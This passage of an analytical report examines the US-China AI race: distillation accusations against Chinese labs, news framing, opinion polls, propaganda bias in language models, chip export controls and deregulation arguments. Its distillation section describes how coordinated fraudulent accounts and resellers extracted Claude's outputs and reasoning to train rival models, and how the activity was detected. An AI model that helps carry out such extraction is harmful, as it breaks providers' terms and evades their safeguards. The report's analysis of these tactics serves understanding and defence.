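The dates also weaken the idea that DeepSeek simply copied OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, and later used GRPO to train R1. But OpenAI was first to show how much a model could gain from long reasoning. Liang and other Chinese critics want China to produce that sort of breakthrough, and none of DeepSeek's three methods is on that scale.

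### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the outputs of its R1 series. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models.

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it thousands of questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. The developer may ask for the reasoning as well as the answer. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Distillation in the strict technical sense also uses the stronger model's internal probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic do not share.

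Some Chinese researchers openly describe distillation, which means training one model on another's output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

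Without such a paper, outsiders can rarely prove distillation. A model's downloadable weights do not include a list of its training texts, and a model that sounds like ChatGPT may have been trained on web pages that contain ChatGPT's writing.

The company that owns the stronger model has better evidence, but it still cannot see what customers do with the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks innocent, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers make the pattern harder to spot by mixing these requests with those of ordinary customers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

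### The accusations

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused companies in China and elsewhere of trying to distil American models, according to CGTN's *Innovation or 'theft'?*. OpenAI did not publish its evidence.

Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026. It accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

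| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

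This is strong evidence if Anthropic's account is accurate, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the same announcement to argue for export controls. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese programmer who used Claude for ordinary work would also break its rules. But ordinary work does not easily explain requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that reasoning is obviously useful for training.

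Anthropic also claimed that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish this. Even if each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3. However, a few thousand well-chosen examples late in training can have a disproportionately large effect.

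The US government soon joined in. *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* (ASIS, 2026) quotes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described "coordinated campaigns" against American models. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the idea that the company had trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two launches. The analyst scaling01 puts the interval at 37 days. Either interval is too short to train such a large model from scratch, but long enough to add new examples in the last stage of training.

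Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and said DeepSeek's published training cost was misleading because it did not account for the data obtained this way.

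The agencies listed the American models and skills they said each company had targeted, but some entries raise doubts. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong, because both American models came out after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights.

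These problems suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic also made against three of the six companies. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work, but scale and sophistication are weak evidence of how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

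### The Chinese replies

A day after the agencies' accusation, China's foreign ministry said the country's AI progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, report that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. But the agencies had already accepted that distillation can be legitimate. They complained that the Chinese companies disguised their requests and broke the terms of use.

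CGTN correctly argues that distillation cannot copy a model's source code or internal design, but a developer can acquire some of a model's abilities without either.

The best reply came from Bo An, who heads the AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Feng (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, quotes him as saying that the "core" claim conflicts with public evidence, whether or not the companies used American outputs. He pointed to their success with fewer chips, lower-precision arithmetic and cleverer designs. DeepSeek's papers support him on this. Distillation cannot explain a smaller key-value cache, which comes from the model's design rather than its training text.

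Officials were somewhat less combative in private. A US official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting if particular conduct amounted to intellectual property theft. The regulators made no firm commitments.

The same official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side denied that distillation had helped, but none of the three sources, all anonymous, offered a measurement of how much.

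### Why followers catch up

There are at least five other explanations for China's rapid progress:

| Explanation | What we should see if it matters a lot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Followers know what works | Late starters in every country catch up quickly | Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in 2024 |
| Leaders publish their research | Followers fall behind when leaders stop publishing | DeepSeek took four months to answer o1, whose methods OpenAI kept secret |
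| China has talented researchers | Foreigners adopt Chinese methods | Meta used GRPO, and Mistral used DeepSeek's architecture |
| Scarce chips force efficiency | Chinese models need less compute for the same score | Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 |
| Developers tune models to popular tests | The gap is wider on secret or unusual tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 |
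| Developers distil American models | Gains are largest in the skills they extract, and progress slows if they lose access | Kimi K3 was strong in coding but weak in mathematics |

The explanations overlap. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025), an opinion article by a former Baidu employee, combines two of them, arguing that years of investment in education and research prepared China to respond when export controls made chips scarce. Scarcity alone explains little, because most countries have even fewer advanced chips and no frontier models. DeepSeek was also not desperately short of chips at first, because its parent company had reportedly stockpiled tens of thousands from Nvidia before the controls.

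Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to distinguish distillation from tuning to benchmarks. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of extracting skills in coding, agent tasks and vision from Claude. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 32 tested these skills. One would expect this focus if Moonshot had distilled Claude, but also if it had trained the model in the skills that popular rankings reward and customers pay for.

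The analyst scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. That roughly matches when, according to the US agencies, several companies were running distillation campaigns, though DeepSeek's had supposedly begun a year earlier. Scaling01 does not consider the analysis a good estimate, and notes that looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies could exaggerate the effect.

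A direct experiment would be more informative. A developer could train the same model twice with equal compute, once with outputs from American models and once without, and compare the two versions on secret tests. Academics could do this with small models, but at the frontier only the companies have the necessary data and chips, and they have little reason to publish an embarrassing result. American companies' efforts to block distillation could provide a second test. If they succeed and the Chinese lag then grows from one release to the next, especially in coding and agent tasks, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers needed it less than US officials believe.

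"The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September, according to ABC News. A model that learned only by imitating another would struggle to surpass it, but Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finding answers that nobody showed it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat every American model on a ranking of website code. So far there is no good evidence either that Chinese companies could keep their present pace without American models to learn from or that they would fall far behind.

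### What Western developers borrow

Western developers also build on other people's work, and increasingly on Chinese work. Besides the companies that adopted DeepSeek's methods, Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. China's commerce ministry has also said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, but the article names none of these companies.

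An important difference is whether the developer permits the copying. DeepSeek published its methods for others to use and released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use, including distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. A Western company may therefore train on R1's answers, but a Chinese company that extracts Claude's answers through false accounts is breaking its contract with Anthropic.

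American companies are less strict about permission when they need other people's material. In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted works without their owners' consent. Several experts Shen cites say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, OpenAI would have to rely on its terms of use in a case against DeepSeek, whereas a novelist whose book OpenAI used could have a copyright claim against it.

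## How national framing changes the reading of the same evidence

People in China, the United States and Europe clearly talk about AI differently, but it is harder to show that they would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. To test this directly, researchers could show the same benchmark result to similar people in several countries, vary only the stated nationality of the company behind it, and ask how impressive the result was. They have mostly relied on less direct evidence, such as the tone of newspapers, opinion polls and the replies of language models.

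### News coverage of DeepSeek

Chinese and Western media both covered DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025. One comparison of the coverage used 27 English-language articles, 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. Software classified passages as positive, neutral or negative by matching their words against built-in lists.

| Outlets | Passages | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
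| Chinese | 490 | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Western | 549 | 8% | 66% | 27% |

About two-thirds of the coverage on each side was neutral. In the rest, Western outlets had more than three times as many negative passages as positive ones, while Chinese outlets had similar numbers of each. Chinese praise centred on innovation, self-reliance and global leadership, and Western criticism on falling share prices, censorship and security. The overall difference is statistically significant but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

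The sample is also smaller than the number of passages suggests, because each article supplied nearly 40 on average. One pessimistic writer could therefore shift the totals noticeably. Chinese outlets that publish in English write largely for foreigners, so the comparison cannot show what most people in China read.

The software recorded the tone of a passage but not its target. Much of the negative language in the Chinese articles was about American export controls and politicians who wanted to restrict DeepSeek. The software counted these passages as negative even though they defended the company. The two groups may therefore have differed more in their attitude to DeepSeek than the table shows.

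### Two American newspapers

*Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) examined a much larger sample of 2,106 articles about Chinese digital technology, 1,019 from The New York Times and 1,087 from The Wall Street Journal. It classified each article's stance as positive, neutral or negative and its frame as threat, competition, cooperation or confrontation. It also recorded whose view the article put forward, called the "sponsor" of the frame.

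The Wall Street Journal used the competition frame more than The New York Times did, and the threat and confrontation frames less. The published statistics imply a Cramér's V of about 0.19, so these two American newspapers differed in their frames about as strongly as Chinese and Western outlets differed in their tone on DeepSeek. The comparison is loose because the categories are different, but it is a reason not to treat "the Western media" as one voice.

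Governments and companies put forward about 73 per cent of the frames in The New York Times and 76 per cent in The Wall Street Journal, so even a neutral reporter may pass on the views of people with something to gain.

Xie and Jiang, who both work in Shanghai, accuse the newspapers of a double standard, in which globalisation is a source of innovation until China benefits and then becomes a security threat. But they examined no Chinese newspapers and no coverage of other foreign competitors, such as South Korea, so they cannot show that the newspapers treated China unusually. They say their study covers 2016 to 2023, but their tests for changes over time cover only 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and neither newspaper's stance changed significantly in that period.

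### Why a difference in tone does not prove bias

Journalists in different countries can frame the same event in opposite ways and still report it accurately. When American technology shares lost more than a trillion dollars, a journalist writing for American investors had bad news to report, while one in Beijing had a success.

To show bias, researchers would need to find errors that consistently favour one side, or different standards for similar achievements. Neither study checked each article's claims about the gap against the measurements available that week, or compared how a newspaper covered similar advances by a domestic company and a foreign rival.

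### Who people think is ahead

Poll answers about who leads in AI are easier to check, because most measurements put the best American models a few months ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 American adults. Those who thought China was more advanced outnumbered those who thought the United States was by three to one. According to Futurism, a poll published earlier that month by the London consultancy Public First found nearly the opposite among Americans.

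| Answer from Americans | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | No figure |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

The answer options explain part of the conflict. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say that the two countries were about equally advanced, while Public First's three figures add up to 100 per cent, leaving no room for that answer. But people who chose China over a tie would presumably still choose China if a tie weren't offered, so the fall from 36 to 24 per cent must have another cause, such as different samples or questions. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, while Public First asked about capability and innovation.

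Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and in 11 of them more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, at least 40 per cent of people in Canada, Britain and France thought China was ahead. Only 23 per cent of people in Germany thought the United States was ahead.

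British and Canadian respondents overrate China, which loyalty to their own country cannot explain. The Next Web suggests that they were influenced by headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models, which is plausible but untested. National loyalty is clearer in the answers about trust, where people trusted models from their own country most.

World opinion is a poor substitute for benchmark scores in judging the AI race, although Futurism proposed that it might give a clearer picture. Few respondents can have compared the leading models on difficult work, and Pew's results suggest that even some experience with chatbots makes little difference. Chatbot users were more likely than others to put the United States ahead (16 per cent against 9 per cent), but 36 per cent of both groups put China ahead.

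Americans also rated Chinese AI highly in an earlier survey, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Each respondent rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. About 46 per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research.

### Why people in China may be more optimistic

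According to one reported comparison, 84 per cent of people in China and 38 per cent in the United States are excited about AI. The difference is large, but people can be excited about a technology without believing their country is winning. The difference also has at least four possible explanations in which nobody has misread the evidence.

Many people in China have seen incomes and everyday technology improve quickly in their lifetimes, and may expect AI to continue the trend. If this experience is a major reason for their optimism about AI, people in other fast-growing countries should be similarly optimistic, and older Chinese people, who have seen the most change, should be at least as optimistic as younger ones.

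Censorship could raise the figure because people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the Communist Party promotes and may read fewer stories about its harms. A Jamestown Foundation survey of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities gives some idea of how freely people answer. About 80 per cent said AI does more good than harm, yet 35 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 per cent opposed it. Many were therefore willing to give a cautious answer, although these were elite students recruited through campus platforms, and supporting a global pause does not directly criticise the government.

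The wording matters too, because a person can be excited about AI and still want strict rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The 84 per cent therefore does not mean that the Chinese public wants AI companies left alone.

Enthusiasm for AI may partly reflect fear of falling behind a colleague or another country. A worker who expects competitors to use AI has a reason to welcome it even if it worries them. A survey that measures only excitement would not detect this fear.

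Some Americans may be more wary of the people in charge of AI than of the technology, which could help explain the American figure. According to Stanford HAI (2026), only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent.

The Lowy Institute argues that these attitudes have practical effects, because Western talk of risk leaves institutions unsure what they may do and slows adoption. As an example, it contrasts China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, with the several bodies that share responsibility for data in Australia. But this is a difference in how the governments are organised, and it could slow Australian hospitals and companies however politicians talked about AI.

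### Does talk of a race change what people support?

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the reported share depends on the survey's scale and which answers are combined. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. Pew found that 43 per cent called it extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, a total of 77 per cent. RAND called its result "a resounding yes". Pew's figures could support the same headline or a much more cautious one, depending on whether the "somewhat important" answers are counted.

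RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It infers that worry about Chinese leadership comes from general attitudes toward China, not from fears about AI.

To find out whether the race story itself changes opinions, researchers have to assign it at random. A GovAI experiment published in 2019 did this and comes closest to a test. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one saying that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

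The message about staying ahead barely changed people's answers. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The warning with Hawking's quotation mentioned the same danger but had little effect, so it is unclear which part of the Musk version persuaded people.

Before the articles, GovAI told all respondents, including the control group, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The weak result for "stay ahead of China" therefore shows only that repeating the race story added little. Respondents' answers on the two policies were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so they did not treat the policies as opposites.

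No comparable recent experiment appears to vary a race or China frame and measure support for AI regulation or civilian AI spending. Two polls come close but lack random assignment. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The title of Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) replaced "other nations" with China.

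The second poll suggests the China argument has limits. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. In a survey a year earlier, most had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Voters evidently want both, but most choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. A poll that asked only about beating China would not have shown this preference.

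### How language models answer

Many people now ask AI models about AI, and the answers can also reflect national narratives. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes what happened when researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 which country would lead the AI race. In English, R1 discussed the United States and a "two-speed" race, while in Chinese it stated the Communist Party's position. This shows that the language can change the answer, but one example can't show how often it does.

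In *Analysis of LLM Bias*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, dates or places, and put each question to both models in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, graded all 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and for hostility to the United States.

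| Share of answers flagged | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| State propaganda, Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| State propaganda, Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| State propaganda, English | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| Anti-American, Simplified Chinese | 5.00% | 0% |
| Anti-American, Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 0% |
| Anti-American, English | 0.42% | 0% |

The amount of propaganda varied more with the language than with the model's country of origin. R1 had 82 flagged answers in Simplified Chinese and one in English, while o3-mini-high had 58 and two. This is probably because both models learned from Chinese texts that repeat official phrasing. The models differed more clearly in hostility to the United States, which GPT-4o flagged only in R1's answers.

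The study provides little evidence about AI in particular. Its closest topic is industry and technology, where the percentages for Simplified Chinese correspond to about 12 flagged answers from R1 and nine from o3-mini-high. A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance.

Using a model as the grader creates other problems. GPT-4o and o3-mini-high both come from OpenAI, so they may have similar standards for what counts as a neutral answer. The model o3-mini, which is essentially one of the two being tested, also wrote and translated the questions. GPT-4o applied a low threshold, flagging an answer as propaganda if it found even weak signs on any of five dimensions.

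Huang and colleagues had one person check some of GPT-4o's grades. They say this person reviewed 30 answers flagged for propaganda and 30 unflagged answers from each model, but their reported accuracy figures fit 15 flagged and 45 unflagged. If so, the person agreed with 12 of the 15 flags on R1's answers and 13 of the 15 on o3-mini-high's. Applying those rates to the Simplified Chinese results would reduce the difference between the models from 24 flagged answers to about 15, before allowing for propaganda that GPT-4o missed.

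The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, and people in Taipei might disagree with people in Beijing about what counts as propaganda. The results would be more convincing if several people from Taiwan, mainland China and elsewhere graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Using a Chinese model as a second grader would also help.

### Four ways to read one result differently

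People can draw different conclusions from the same accurate information by choosing different indicators. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, reported where the United States and China each led in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, and also noted that South Korea ranked first in patent applications per person.

The choice of comparison can matter as much, as Stanford HAI and CAISI showed in spring 2026 when they measured Chinese models against different American ones. In another example, admirers of DeepSeek compared the $5.6 million it reported for training its base model with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies invest in AI. But DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training of one model and left out earlier research and experiments. A fair comparison would use either the cost of a single training run or total spending for both sides.

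Expectations affect how large an advance seems. A Chinese model only four months behind would astonish someone who believed the gap was two years, but someone who already expected four months would learn little from it. Some commentators called DeepSeek's success a "Sputnik moment". *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the success fell short of that, partly because DeepSeek still depended on American-made hardware. Yet the paper still uses the comparison, warning that the next Chinese breakthrough might deserve the name if the United States does not do more.

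People also discount what rivals say about themselves. Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* (2025) notes that some AI leaders doubted DeepSeek's account of its funding or the number of Nvidia chips it had used. Such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose two readers both see a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company can train a leading model cheaply, and the company announces that it has. The first reader thinks the announcement is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and should now see a 50 per cent chance. The second expects companies to exaggerate, so puts that ratio at only one and a half, and should see a 27 per cent chance.

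Both readers have reasoned correctly from different levels of trust. The second reader would be biased only if they more readily believed similar announcements from companies at home, without evidence that those companies were more honest. Independent tests reduce the need to trust a company, but readers must then trust the tester.

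## How the stories enter government decisions

A politician who announces a decision usually gives a reason that voters will accept, which may not be the reason for making it. A speech about beating China is therefore weak evidence that the race story caused anything. Four questions give a better test of a story's influence:

1. Did the people who made the decision use the story to justify it?
2. Did the story come before the decision?
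3. Would lobbying, trade bargaining or military need explain the decision without the story?
4. Would a different story about the same facts have led to a different decision?

The last question can't be tested directly, but a government sometimes changes its story while the facts stay much the same, which comes close to a test.

There is some reason to expect the stories to have modest effects on government decisions. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) summarises a study of 200 official AI policy documents from the United States and China, issued between 2016 and July 2024. The national documents differed sharply, but the local ones were surprisingly similar across the two countries. California and Guangdong both concentrated on universities, talent and partnerships with technology companies, while Montana and Qinghai had modest, general plans. Wealth and technical capacity explained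 local policy better than the political system did. However, the study compares documents, not government spending. Local governments also don't control exports or diplomacy, where a story about foreign rivals should matter most.

### American chip export controls

The US Commerce Department announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It justified them mainly on military grounds, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons and plan operations. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". A story about national leadership came before the controls, but ChatGPT was released after them, and the best-known essays about a race to AGI came two years later.

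Military need explains most of the 2022 decision. It explains the breadth of the controls less well, because they also stopped chip sales to ordinary Chinese internet companies. Officials could answer that they had no way to stop those companies from passing chips to the army. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead explains the breadth more simply.

American policy has since changed direction several times, and each decision fits one version of the race narrative better than the other.

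| Date | Decision | Version it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict advanced chips and the machines that make them | Race for a decisive lead |
| April 2025 | Halt sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits | Race for a decisive lead |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Race for users |
| December 2025 | Allow licensed sales of the more powerful H200 | Race for users |
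| November 2026 | Require licences when Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad | Race for a decisive lead |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 chip to China after only three months, though China was no less of a rival by then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the administration wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a clear example of treating AI competition as a race for users.

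Lutnick also said that the sales were part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed and China had begun to restrict. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the reversal. In August 2025 the company agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales, and Trump later set the government's share of H200 sales at 25 per cent. The magnets, the lobbying or the revenue could each explain the decision without the story, though the story probably made the bargain easier to defend in a party that regards China as America's main adversary.

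Officials then seem to have been eager to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

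The November 2026 rule tightened controls instead. Before it, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The new rule treats such remote access as an export. It also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

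Moolenaar did not write the rule, so this shows that the story helped win support for it, not that it caused it.

The administration still allows China to buy the H200, so it has not fully chosen between the two versions. It tries to sell chips good enough to keep Chinese customers but too weak to let Chinese developers catch up, though nobody has shown that such a chip exists.

### Did the controls slow China?

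The chip export controls may have slowed Chinese developers at first but helped Chinese chipmakers later, because some of the money that would have gone to Nvidia goes to Huawei, which can spend it on designing better chips. Whether this tradeoff favors the United States depends largely on how soon one expects AGI.

The evidence that the chip bans have hurt China is fairly strong. It includes Liang's complaint about the bans and the trouble Chinese companies have serving all their customers. Critics reply that Chinese developers still came within months of the frontier, partly by learning to use less compute.

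Smuggling and foreign rentals weaken the arguments both for and against chip controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. China's progress is then weak evidence of how its developers would do under controls that worked, and critics can't cite it as proof that chips don't matter. Supporters have to explain why they expect the next rule to be harder to evade than the earlier ones.

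The rental rule should provide better evidence. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. If the rule is effective and chips matter as much as its supporters believe, Chinese developers should fall further behind over the following year or two. The rule is also costly for American companies and their partners. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule's release.

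### The China argument against domestic rules

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety tests, warned that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but he objected instead that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not a company used them in risky settings. Many of the companies that opposed the bill are based in California, so lobbying alone could also explain the veto.

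In 2025, a year after vetoing the AI safety bill SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the meantime, DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look much stronger. If fear of China had decided the veto, he should have been less willing to sign a law in 2025. The lower cost of complying with SB 53 is a better explanation for why he signed it.

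Supporters of a national moratorium on state AI laws used the argument more heavily. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson report that a trade group's leader called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and that advertisements warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to one.

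Neither vote shows clearly how much support the moratorium had. It was a small part of the House bill, and one Republican who voted for the bill said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. Still, the China argument failed to win over senators who wanted states to be able to protect children and artists. Almost all of those senators accepted that America was competing with China, but not that state laws would decide the outcome.

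### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, offers the fullest criticism of the argument. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He grants that AI creates real problems of national security, and asks whether deregulation would solve them. It would do so only if three assumptions were true:

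- A country that moves faster by dropping its rules gains a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down a great deal.
- The extra speed makes the country safer overall, even without the rules.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Those figures, from Stanford HAI's 2025 report, are percentages of Arena scores and therefore mean little. They also don't show that the lead will end, because a small lead can last for years, as the American one has. Abiri's argument is stronger when applied to the advantage a country gains by dropping a rule. If an American company skips its safety tests and releases a model two months early, its rivals can also start learning from that model two months early.

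Abiri relies largely on research about environmental regulation to assess the cost of rules. Such regulation has usually had small effects on competitiveness, and Abiri credits emission standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The European evidence on the GDPR is less encouraging, especially for small companies.

Abiri's case against the third assumption is the strongest. He argues that deregulation today removes tools against cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In a few years, it could remove the screening of DNA orders and the tests that might stop a small group from making a biological weapon. Later, it could leave governments with no means of controlling AGI. A country that drops these protections exposes its own people, even if its companies win. If each country deregulates because it fears the other, both end up less safe, which explains the paper's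 title.

The main reply is that rules in one country burden that country without restraining anyone else. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument to the Senate in 2023, in the testimony from which Abiri takes his three periods, when he said that halting American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Amodei was talking about a complete halt, but a weaker form of the argument applies to any burdensome rule. Suppose the United States forbids its companies to release a model that could help to design a virus, and a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable model six months later. The American rule has provided six months of safety, which may be valuable but is much less than its supporters hoped for.

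That reply is weak when the danger comes from the regulated company itself. If a bank in Ohio uses an American model to reject loan applicants unfairly, a rule against doing so protects those applicants whatever DeepSeek does. Safety rules also don't always reduce a technical lead. If a developer must test a model for a month before release, it can still use the model to build the next one during that month, though it loses a month of sales and so has less money for compute. The China argument is therefore strongest against rules that limit what American companies can build, and it gives little reason to oppose most others.

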